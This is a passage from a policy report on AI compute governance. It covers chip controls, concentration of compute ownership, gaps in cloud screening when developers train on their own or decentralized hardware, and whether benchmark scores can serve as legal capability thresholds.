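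Input controls can provide some of that time. Suppose a dangerous capability first costs $174 million to train, the price of 10²⁶ FLOP on rented H100s, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. After four years it is about $2 million. If chip controls reliably kept unapproved buyers from getting more than $2 million worth of compute, even a group with $174 million would have to wait four years. After that, the controls would no longer keep the capability from anyone with $2 million. The value of the delay depends on how governments use it, so spending on resilience is as much a reason to want chip controls as a substitute for them.

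### What each camp would have to show

Supporters of the chips-first view would have to show that smuggled chips rarely end up together in large clusters. The value of the chips in criminal cases doesn't show how concentrated they are, and 30,000 chips spread over 300 buyers are a very different problem from 30,000 in one building. Supporters would also have to show that any hardware able to replace today's accelerators would still come from a few factories in countries willing to cooperate.

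Critics who would drop input controls need evidence that defences can be ready before dangerous capabilities become cheap to obtain. For cyberattacks, they could compare how long hospitals take to fix a known software weakness with how long a new hacking ability takes to spread from the leading developers' models to ones anyone can download. The case is harder to make for biological weapons, because new vaccines and better ventilation take far longer to roll out than a software patch.

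Those who favour rules on sites, cloud services or developers need only show that, even without special controls on chips, anyone who evades the rules will lack the compute to do much harm. That is plausible as long as nearly all frontier compute belongs to large companies with customers, bank accounts and buildings that a court can reach.

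## Whether frontier computing stays in the hands of a few operators

Whichever chips operators use, rules on sites, cloud services, models and chips are all easier to enforce when few organisations have enough compute to train a frontier model. Suppose an agency has 20 inspectors in teams of four, and a team needs three weeks to visit an operator and write its report. Allowing for holidays, the agency can make about 80 visits a year. It could visit each of ten operators eight times a year, but each of a thousand only once every 12 years or so. The agency would also notice at once if one of ten operators stopped filing, whereas with a thousand it might not know who ought to be filing.

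### Suppliers, owners and developers

People who call AI compute concentrated may mean that few companies sell the chips, that few own them, or that few use them to develop frontier models. Export controls and features built into chips depend on the number of sellers, since a buyer can buy elsewhere if there are many. Data center licensing and cloud screening depend on the number of owners. Capability tests and registers depend on the number of developers.

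The number of large chip owners and the number of developers can change independently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the biggest users of compute but own very little of it. If both bought all the chips they use, there would be two more large owners but the same number of developers.

Nvidia still supplies most of the world's AI compute, but Google's TPUs are gaining. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

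Epoch AI estimates that five companies increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. The shift away from GPUs has so far contributed to this concentration. The five own only about 60% of the compute from Nvidia chips, but Epoch AI also counts all chips made to Google's and Amazon's own designs as theirs. Google, the largest owner, gets about three quarters of its compute from TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. If Broadcom sells TPUs widely to other companies, the same shift could instead spread ownership.

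Five developers lead in the use of compute. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, which cover research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
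| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million, well under half of the world's stock. Epoch AI thinks the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

### How good the ownership figures are

Nobody publishes a list of who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from sellers' revenue and typical prices, then divides them among owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. For example, it infers Oracle's share partly from its capital spending, which was about half of Meta's. Nvidia states roughly how much of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers as a group, so the combined share of the five is probably more reliable than the figure for any one of them.

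The trend may also be reversing. Nvidia said that customers other than the five companies led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the five companies' share of Nvidia's sales from over 55% to 53%. One quarter is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the 71% will keep rising.

Owners outside the top five hold 29% of the world's AI compute, or more than 4 million of the more than 15 million H100 equivalents in existence. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer clouds that specialise in AI, has about 850,000 of these and SpaceXAI about 550,000, which leaves roughly 3 million. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed, so the remaining chips could make up about 100 clusters of that size. That is an upper limit on the number of operators, since many of the chips are scattered or busy with other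 work, but it is far above ten.

Owners outside the top five can also gain compute while their share shrinks. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If the world's stock tripled and the smaller owners' share fell from 29% to 20%, they would still have about twice as much compute as before. The number of owners with a dangerous amount of compute matters more to an inspector than the top five's share.

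### China and other gaps

The biggest gap in the data is China. Epoch AI puts all official Chinese purchases in one category, so its figures can't show how many large operators China has. It estimates that Chinese customers have officially bought Nvidia chips equal to about 400,000 H100s since 2022, in addition to Huawei's chips. It separately estimates that chips equal to another 300,000 to 1.6 million H100s were smuggled in during 2024 and 2025. At the top of that range, the smuggled chips would amount to four times the official Nvidia purchases.

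Trade records suggest that a lot is missing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems, and it leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters.

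The known Chinese sites are much smaller than the American ones but big enough to matter. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a 170-megawatt data center in Inner Mongolia that uses only Huawei's Ascend chips and has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. It has 7% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but at 40% of peak speed it could still complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days.

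Ownership figures also exclude compute that a company rents. If a Chinese developer rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia before the November 2026 rule, the data would count those chips only in their owner's fleet. Epoch AI also doesn't record which country an owner's chips are in. A separate estimate from customs records puts 72% of the AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. The similarity between the American share and the 71% that the five companies own is a coincidence.

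### The largest sites

Colossus 2, at an estimated 946 megawatts, was the largest operating AI data center in September 2026. By November, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, came third with 824 megawatts. These figures include power for the computing equipment but not for cooling.

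Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements. When it knows which chips a data center uses, it multiplies their number by the server power per chip. Otherwise it estimates power from the size of the cooling equipment, which is less reliable. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's true figure is probably between 740 and 1,450 megawatts. The order of the top three is therefore uncertain.

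Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Some of the largest sites share a user. Anthropic uses New Carlisle and began using Colossus 2 in June 2026, so a regulator that licensed two sites might be dealing with only one developer.

The number of large sites is growing quickly. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses above 100 megawatts that developers have announced since early 2021. Sastry and colleagues' figure for 2023 was about 140 data centers of that size. Some of the announced campuses will never open and some won't be for AI, but an agency that based its plans on 140 sites should probably revise them.

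### What a frontier model costs

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. On H100s rented at $2.50 an hour and running at 40% of peak speed, that would cost about $870 million. The answer depends heavily on those two assumptions. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

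Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For most models, the cost estimates are based on developers achieving 15% to 35% of peak chip speed in the main training phase and paying $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. On those assumptions, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $120 million to $560 million, and a run the size of Grok 4's costs five times as much.

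Companies that own their chips pay less for a training run than the rental price. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of what owners pay, which spread the cost of the hardware over its working life. By these estimates, the most expensive run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

Developers spend far more on finding out what to train than on the final training runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about 10% of that went to the final training runs for models it released. Denain and Wu found similar proportions at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax (23% of $141 million) and Z.ai (12% of $216 million).

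A newcomer might therefore copy a leader for much less than the leader spent, because it can skip most of the failed experiments. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax does, and Anthropic says MiniMax also collected over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude to learn from. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu rightly call the evidence from only three companies inconclusive.

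### Why there are so few

The most obvious cause of concentration is the capital required. A one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion before it opens, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In June 2026, the five largest owners' combined capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Developers can avoid the upfront cost by renting, but renting is also expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

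If other digital accelerators replace GPUs, competition may reduce Nvidia's profit margin, but enough accelerators to draw a gigawatt of power will still cost billions of dollars. More efficient chips reduce the price of training a given model, but they don't help a newcomer catch up with a leader that has bought just as many. Analog chips could reduce that price further if they work for training, again without helping the newcomer catch up. Several small owners can combine their machines by spreading a training run over many sites, but together they still have to pay for all the machines.

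Energy made up only 2% to 6% of training costs in Epoch AI's 2024 study, but power still limits entry because few places can deliver so much of it at once. A demand of 30 gigawatts would take about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Some companies now plan their own off-grid power plants. American Affairs' *The Scramble for AI Computing Power* warned in 2024 that poor grids were pushing clusters onto companies' own premises, which could fragment AI governance.

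Replacing GPUs with TPUs would hardly affect whether frontier computing stays in the hands of a few operators. More efficient chips would help newcomers by letting them train a given model with an ordinary industrial grid connection, and low-power analog chips would help them even more. Training across multiple sites probably does the most to make enough electricity easier to get, because 20 grid connections of 7 megawatts each are much easier to get than one of 140 megawatts.

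New hardware could make engineering talent more of a barrier, at least at first. Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs in the 2024 study. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Any new digital accelerator needs engineers who can make it work well, and Google has had years to develop that expertise in its staff. Analog chips might also require new methods for training models, and training a model across many sites takes extra engineering work. A small team would be no worse off only if the change were to more efficient versions of today's chips.

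The last possible cause, preferential access to GPUs, seems weaker than people often assume. The biggest buyers pay 5% to 10% less for Nvidia servers than smaller clouds do, so they get only about 3% to 6% more chips per dollar than the average customer. Early delivery is probably worth more, but some of the smaller clouds get that too.

Other digital accelerators would reduce Nvidia's power to choose its customers but wouldn't end other shortages. Epoch AI reports that high-bandwidth memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, and that Huawei, which doesn't depend on Nvidia, can't get enough of it. More efficient chips let everyone who has some of the scarce supply do more with it. Multi-site training lets a developer use older or mixed chips that the largest companies don't want. Analog chips that compute in their own memory could avoid both the memory shortage and the wait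 for manufacturing capacity at TSMC, so they would do the most to end preferential access.

### Does cheaper hardware help newcomers or leaders?

One reason to expect newcomers is that training is getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the performance buyers get per dollar of AI chip rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, so the hardware cost of a fixed training run fell by about a third each year. Better training methods reduce it further. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year, but this is the cost of running models and shouldn't be applied to training. Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 also suggests that many more developers will reach today's frontier.

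The leaders may stay ahead because they buy more when prices fall. In 2023, a leaked Anthropic pitch to investors predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Anthropic was trying to raise money, but spending since then has been roughly consistent with that prediction. The hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), even though chips delivered more performance per dollar. OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in two years. The five largest owners' share rose by eight percentage points during the two years when chips became much cheaper.

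Both cases can be right. The evidence so far suggests that the leading companies train the most capable models, while newcomers can match models from a few years ago. An agency that only wants to monitor the most capable models may therefore have about ten companies to deal with for years.

### How fast a fixed capability spreads

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model whose final training run costs $1 billion, slightly more than the rental estimate for Grok 4, and the cost of training a model with that capability then falls threefold a year. Hardware gains of 49% a year account for slightly more than a third of that decline on a logarithmic scale, and better methods, at about twofold a year, account for the rest.

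Nobody has ranked every organisation by what it would spend on one training run, so we assume that the tenth largest budget is $300 million, the hundredth $30 million and the thousandth $3 million. This means about a hundred organisations would be willing to spend at least $30 million on a single model, which is about what MiniMax and Z.ai each spent on a year's final training runs.

The waiting time in years is log(cost ÷ budget) ÷ log 3. For the hundredth organisation, the cost has to fall by a factor of 33, which takes about 3.2 years (log 33 ÷ log 3).

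| Assumption | 10 organisations | 100 organisations | 1,000 organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost falls threefold a year | 1.1 years | 3.2 years | 5.3 years |
| The same, and budgets double every year | 0.7 years | 2.0 years | 3.2 years |
| The same as the first row, but the newcomer must spend ten times the cost of the final run | 3.2 years | 5.3 years | 7.4 years |
| Only hardware improves, by 49% a year | 3.0 years | 8.8 years | 14.6 years |

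In the third row, the same budgets have to cover all of a newcomer's research, as if it had to repeat a leader's experiments. The dates in the first and third rows differ by about two years at each stage, which is how long secrecy about methods could delay newcomers. A sudden tenfold fall in hardware costs, perhaps from photonic chips, would also bring every date in the first row forward by about two years. A hundred organisations could then afford the capability after about 13 months. If only the leaders could buy the new chips, the dates for everyone else wouldn't change.

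With 80 visits a year, the agency could just about manage a hundred organisations, but not a thousand. On the first row's figures, it has a little over five years before it needs a method that doesn't rely on visiting every organisation. Many organisations that can afford the training run will never attempt it, so the number that do will be lower, but the agency would still have to find out which ones had.

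### Signs that concentration is failing

An agency could watch for several changes, most of them in data that somebody already collects:

- The five largest owners' share of AI compute falls for four quarters in a row. Nvidia's statements about its largest customers would give an early hint.
- The number of owners with at least 29,000 H100 equivalents, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, passes about 50. No public source counts them now, and a reporting rule for data centers could.
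- A company with less than $100 million a year for compute matches a leading model within a few months, without having trained on that model's outputs.
- Somebody trains a near-frontier model on chips that need neither a leading-edge factory nor high-bandwidth memory.
- Chip sales grow faster than the capacity that researchers can find at known sites. Epoch AI's survey of large data centers still covers only a minority of the world's AI compute, so the gap is already wide, and a growing one would mean that more of the chips were going to places nobody was watching.

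## What cloud screening misses when training happens elsewhere

A cloud provider can screen only its own customers. When a developer trains on its own machines, nobody outside the company asks about its purpose or records its chip-hours. Ansari notes that providers' billing records don't cover computers on a company's own premises.

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI all belong to companies with large numbers of their own AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 these three labs together used about 3.2 million of the 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the five leading developers. Even a perfect cloud screening law could therefore miss about half of the five developers' compute, though the true share is probably somewhat lower because Meta also rents from cloud companies.

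### Where developers train frontier models in 2026

Some developers are part of a cloud company. Microsoft AI trained its model in Azure, and Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs. Azure could complete a customer form for Microsoft AI, but one part of Microsoft would be checking another.

Anthropic, by contrast, is an outside customer. It rents TPUs from Google and uses Amazon's New Carlisle site, which runs mostly on Amazon's own Trainium chips, so a rule that applied only to GPUs would miss the site. Amazon can identify its customer whatever chips it uses, but an identity check adds little here because Anthropic's use of the site is already public, and usage records are more useful. Amazon also seems unlikely to refuse Anthropic service, since it has invested billions of dollars in the company and built the site for it.

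Crusoe developed OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and Oracle runs the machines there for OpenAI. Most screening proposals would make Oracle responsible for screening, because it sells the compute.

Meta trains at a site it owns. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) reports that Meta trained its Muse models on the first phase of Prometheus, a cluster in New Albany, Ohio. The cluster has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings, and Meta plans to expand it to about a million. Two years ago the site was an ordinary data center for web traffic. Meta must keep good records, since it reports that its Muse Wonder training runs were interrupted about once every 47,000 GPU-hours. A cloud provider would have similar logs for a customer's runs, but only Meta has the logs from Prometheus.

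A data center owner can also become a cloud provider. SpaceXAI built its Colossus 1 site to train its own Grok models, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user. A screening law would have required nothing of SpaceXAI until Anthropic became the user, and would have applied from then on even if the chips were the same.

| Arrangement | Example | Who would have to screen | Are provider and developer one company? |
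|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own cloud | Microsoft AI on Azure, 8,192 GPUs for one run | Microsoft | Yes |
| Site built for one tenant | New Carlisle, 1,037 megawatts; Abilene, 824 megawatts | Amazon; Oracle | No, but Amazon has a stake in Anthropic |
| Specialist cloud | CoreWeave, about 850,000 H100 equivalents in all | CoreWeave | No |
| Site owned by the developer | Meta's Prometheus, hundreds of thousands of GPUs | Nobody, unless the owner takes customers | Yes |

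Developer-owned sites will remain important. Epoch AI projects that the five largest sites now planned will together have about 9,100 megawatts of computing power by 2028. Meta's Hyperion and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 account for about 3,200 of those megawatts.

### Specialist clouds and resellers

Specialist clouds, often called neoclouds, rent out AI hardware and little else. CoreWeave is the largest, and its customers include the coding company Cognition. *Cognition Scales AI Agent Infrastructure* (Gayton, 2026) discusses Cognition's continuous training there. Nobody publishes an official count of neoclouds, but the research firm SemiAnalysis was tracking about 200 GPU rental providers in late 2025. A regulator would therefore have to deal with far more neoclouds than hyperscale clouds.

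Current rules cover specialist clouds unevenly. The US rule of November 2026 applies only to data centers abroad, and a cloud with fewer than about 760 H100s can't exceed the rule's limit of 12 million TPP, whoever its customers are. Larger clouds would find it harder to argue that they fall outside the rule because, as Morrison Foerster points out, it still covers a controlled chip after a foreign manufacturer has built it into its own product.

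The Bureau of Industry and Security also says it will consider import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion. That gives host governments a reason to supervise local clouds themselves. If there are hundreds of small operators, this supervision may matter more than the bureau's own inspections.

Another American duty comes with the export licence for the chips. Under the January 2026 policy on exports to China and Macau, set out in the Federal Register (2026), the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. This duty applies to the owner, whether or not it calls itself a cloud provider. But a cloud provider that bought Huawei's chips would not need the licence, so it would not have the duty.

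When a customer rents computing power through a reseller, the reseller knows who the customer is, and the owner of the machines knows how many chip-hours were used. Unless the law makes them exchange records, neither can tell when a particular customer is approaching a threshold. The November rule requires data centers abroad to check who their resellers' customers are, but American data centers have no equivalent duty.

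New kinds of chips could change who the cloud providers are. DCD's *A new neocloud for the agentic Edge* describes Vector Core Compute, a cloud that hopes to compete by using machines from SambaNova, which makes its own AI processors. It can be screened much like a GPU cloud because it also has customers and bills them. Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized processors, sells both machines and access to machines in its own data centers.

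If more chipmakers kept their machines and sold only access, screening would reach more users, because anyone who wanted to train on those chips would have to be the maker's customer. Google offered its TPUs this way for years before it began letting outside companies have their own. But governments would lose a useful record. When Nvidia sells chips to a cloud company, both have an invoice, and investigators can compare the two. A chipmaker that runs its own cloud has no such buyer, so an official who doubted its figures would have to ask the factory that made the chips.

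The November rule would work better for Cerebras's chips than for those of some other new chipmakers. Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops for its latest processor. If that is its speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, each processor has a TPP of 2 million, and seven would exceed the limit. The rule might not cover a cloud built on analog chips, even if the cloud company knew who all its customers were.

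### Why training can spread over many sites

Large companies spread training across sites because no single site can supply enough power. Epoch AI cites the chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, who said some locations could readily support one gigawatt but five would "take some work". *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to join such clusters across regions. GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were both trained on several clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

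Splitting training between distant data centers slows it only slightly if the connection is good. NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on about 3,000 GPUs, first in one data center and then in two about 1,000 kilometres apart. Training across both sites ran at over 96% of the single-site speed.

The conventional training method is impractical over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years, nearly all of it spent sending corrections. DiLoCo methods reduce this traffic by having sites exchange corrections less often. Each site can also send only the largest changes, rounded to take up less data, and save the rest for later. Some systems send data in the background while the chips keep working.

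Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, shows how much this helps. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, had each participant process 30 batches between exchanges and compressed each exchange more than 146-fold. Together, these steps meant participants sent over 4,000 times less data than if they had exchanged full corrections after every batch. Each 20 minutes of computing needed about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time.

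Companies with plenty of electricity have another reason to make their machines less dependent on one another: conventional training can stall when a single chip fails. At Meta's rate of one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, a run on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 28 minutes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) simulated failures among 2.4 million chips. The system did useful work 40% of the time when it ran as one group that could drop failed chips, and 86% of the time when it was divided into 16 groups that didn't wait for one another.

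None of this makes much difference to screening when the developer owns all the sites or rents them from one provider. A run is harder to screen when many people each contribute a few machines.

### The largest public runs

The table lists pretraining runs carried out over the internet, with INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, included for comparison. Compute is calculated as six operations per parameter per token, and the last column compares it with Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4.

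| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute, FLOP | Participants | Grok 4's compute is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 groups of 8 GPUs, by invitation | about 8,300 times |
| Consilience, first run (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | By invitation | about 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 in all, about 17 at a time | about 1,000 times |
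| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines | about 19,000 times |

Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could help train Covenant-72B. A round with the maximum of 20 contributors therefore used at least 160 GPUs, slightly more than two GB200 racks hold. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which is respectable for a volunteer project but only slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023.

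Pluralis-8B is much smaller but arguably more novel, because most of its contributors used consumer GPUs. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided the model into seven stages and gave each machine only one, so contributors didn't need enough memory for the whole model. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run was 63% as efficient as a conventional H100 cluster.

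Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across machines because most of the work is generating attempts, which each machine can do separately. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project, coordinated more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Its compute isn't comparable with the totals in the table because the project didn't train that model from scratch.

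### How fast the open runs are growing

In March 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* treated decentralized training as a problem for later. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion that December. It expected the techniques to work at much larger scale but doubted that the projects could gather enough compute. Lidin and colleagues had to extend the training schedule for Covenant-72B because fewer participants joined than planned, which fits Epoch AI's doubt.

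Compute use in the newer runs appears to be growing more slowly than the 20-fold a year Epoch AI estimated earlier. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did some 15 months before. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, about the same as at the frontier, and if it continued, the open runs would never catch up. But two runs are a weak basis for a trend, and one large donor could change it.

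Open training runs could still reach a fixed threshold. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP. If compute grows fivefold a year, an open run would reach that threshold in early 2028. If it grows 20-fold a year, one would reach it in the spring of 2027. Volunteers have assembled enough computing before. At its peak, the protein-simulation project Folding@home performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This comparison overstates what volunteers could train, because training loses efficiency as more participants join. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a run with 10,000 participants might need six times as much compute for the same result.

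The open runs are therefore a poor reason to stop screening the largest developers, though they do raise doubts about whether screening could keep a capability rare for long. Epoch AI similarly concludes that such projects limit which models a government can regulate through large data centers.

### Extending the duty beyond cloud providers

The most direct fix is to put the duty on whoever operates the machines, whether or not they have a customer. Executive Order 14110 did this for clusters above its threshold, so a developer that owned its cluster had to report it. Under a new law of this kind, Meta would log the chip-hours of its own large runs, name the people responsible, and notify an authority at the same points as a cloud provider would for a customer's run.

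Critics could fairly object that companies would be screening themselves. A developer has more reason to conceal its own training run than a cloud provider has to conceal a customer's, because the developer keeps the benefit while the provider risks a penalty for someone else's. But the duty would at least create records that the company could be punished for falsifying, and it would cover the trading firm that trains on its own hardware and releases nothing.

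The duty doesn't depend on the chip, but a trigger measured in TPP or chip-hours would. A law could instead cover any company that had spent more than, for example, $100 million on AI hardware. At $30,000 each, that buys about 3,300 H100s, enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Like other spending thresholds, this one would work for any chip, but lawmakers would have to lower it over time.

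Adding up usage across providers would deal with customers who rent from several clouds. Germany has done something similar with loans for decades. Lenders report every borrower who owes them €1 million or more, and the central bank adds up each borrower's loans, counting linked companies as one borrower. It then tells the lenders the total without naming the other lenders. A compute register could work the same way, so that a small specialist cloud would learn when a customer that rents little from it rents a great deal elsewhere.

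Matching customers in this way requires reliable names, common identification numbers for companies, and cooperation between countries, none of which depends on chips. Adding up their usage in FLOP does depend on chips, since one customer might rent H100s from one cloud and TPUs from another. Measuring spending instead would avoid converting between chips, but it would understate the usage of a customer with a large discount. A register would also do little about the open runs. Covenant-72B had at least 70 participants, and if each had rented its own GPUs, they would have appeared in the register as at least 70 small customers with no common owner.

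Duties on colocation landlords are the least dependent on hardware. A landlord could report each tenant that uses more than a set amount of power and say whether the tenant uses the machines itself or rents them out. That would help an authority find both small specialist clouds and companies that train on their own machines in someone else's building. The landlord wouldn't have to know what the machines compute. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a tenant with 3,300 of them draws about 4.6 megawatts, which is easy to notice. If chips did ten times as much work per watt, the same capacity would draw less than half a megawatt, as many ordinary tenants do. The duty also wouldn't apply to Meta at Prometheus, because Meta has no landlord there.

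For the open runs, the organiser is the obvious party to carry the legal duty. The largest projects don't quite fit the definition of decentralised training in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, because somebody coordinates them. Pluralis ran a service that admitted every machine to the run, and Covenant AI's system selected which contributions to use in each round. Either company could have told an authority the planned model size and amount of data before training began, whatever chips the volunteers owned. Identifying the volunteers would be harder. Lidin and colleagues could count only account numbers, which can pass from one person to another, so even they don't know exactly how many people took part.

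## How well capability can be measured for legal purposes

A capability trigger can apply to a model wherever its developer trained it, whether in one data center or on hundreds of volunteers' machines. But it needs a test that can support a legal duty. Two competent testers should get the same result, the result should be hard for developers or models to distort, and a score should mean much the same several years later.

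### How fast tests wear out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist days. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name solved 40 of the 41 private problems, or 97.6%, in September 2026.

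If a legislature had decided in July 2025 to regulate every model that scored above 50%, the law would have covered no model for at least eight months. By September 2026 it would have covered all five OpenAI and Anthropic models for which OpenAI gives scores, the lowest of which was 73%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If a developer's score on the earlier version had triggered a legal duty, the developer would have had good grounds for appeal.

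Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, rose from 8% in early 2025 to 74.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The later model had tools and the earlier ones did not, so the rise overstates the improvement in the models themselves. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks generally saturate within one to three years, which is less time than the EU's AI Act took to get from proposal to law.

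One way to make a test last longer is to use problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model has a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). The grading is fully repeatable, and no model could have learned the answers beforehand. But Epoch AI reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by the end of October, and models trained later may learn those solutions from the internet.

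Another approach is to avoid a maximum score. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) measures how far a model's program beats one written by a human, so scores can keep rising after models overtake the human. This should delay saturation, though the benchmark is too new to show by how much.

### Composite indices

A composite index can outlast any single test because its operator can add harder tests as the old ones wear out. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

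expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%. If its capability is half a unit higher and the slope is 2, the predicted score is 73%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The index therefore often compares two models that have no benchmark in common.

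The units of Epoch AI's capability scale are arbitrary, set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). A statute using this scale would have to name these reference models as well as the threshold.

Capability scores have a wide error range for a legal threshold. In data from August 2026, Epoch AI scores Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, with a range from 158.2 to 169.2. That 11-point range equals more than nine months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. A legal threshold of 155 would fall inside the ranges of models scoring from about 149 (Grok 4.3 Beta) to 158 (Claude Opus 4.8). Scores can also change even if the model stays the same. GPT-5 nano scores 138.8 in one Epoch AI data set and 140.9 in another, probably because the available test results differed.

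Whoever chooses the benchmarks can influence the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. They also found that Claude models did better on a coding test, and worse on a test that used images, than their overall capability predicted. A general score could therefore fail to show that a model is unusually good at biology.

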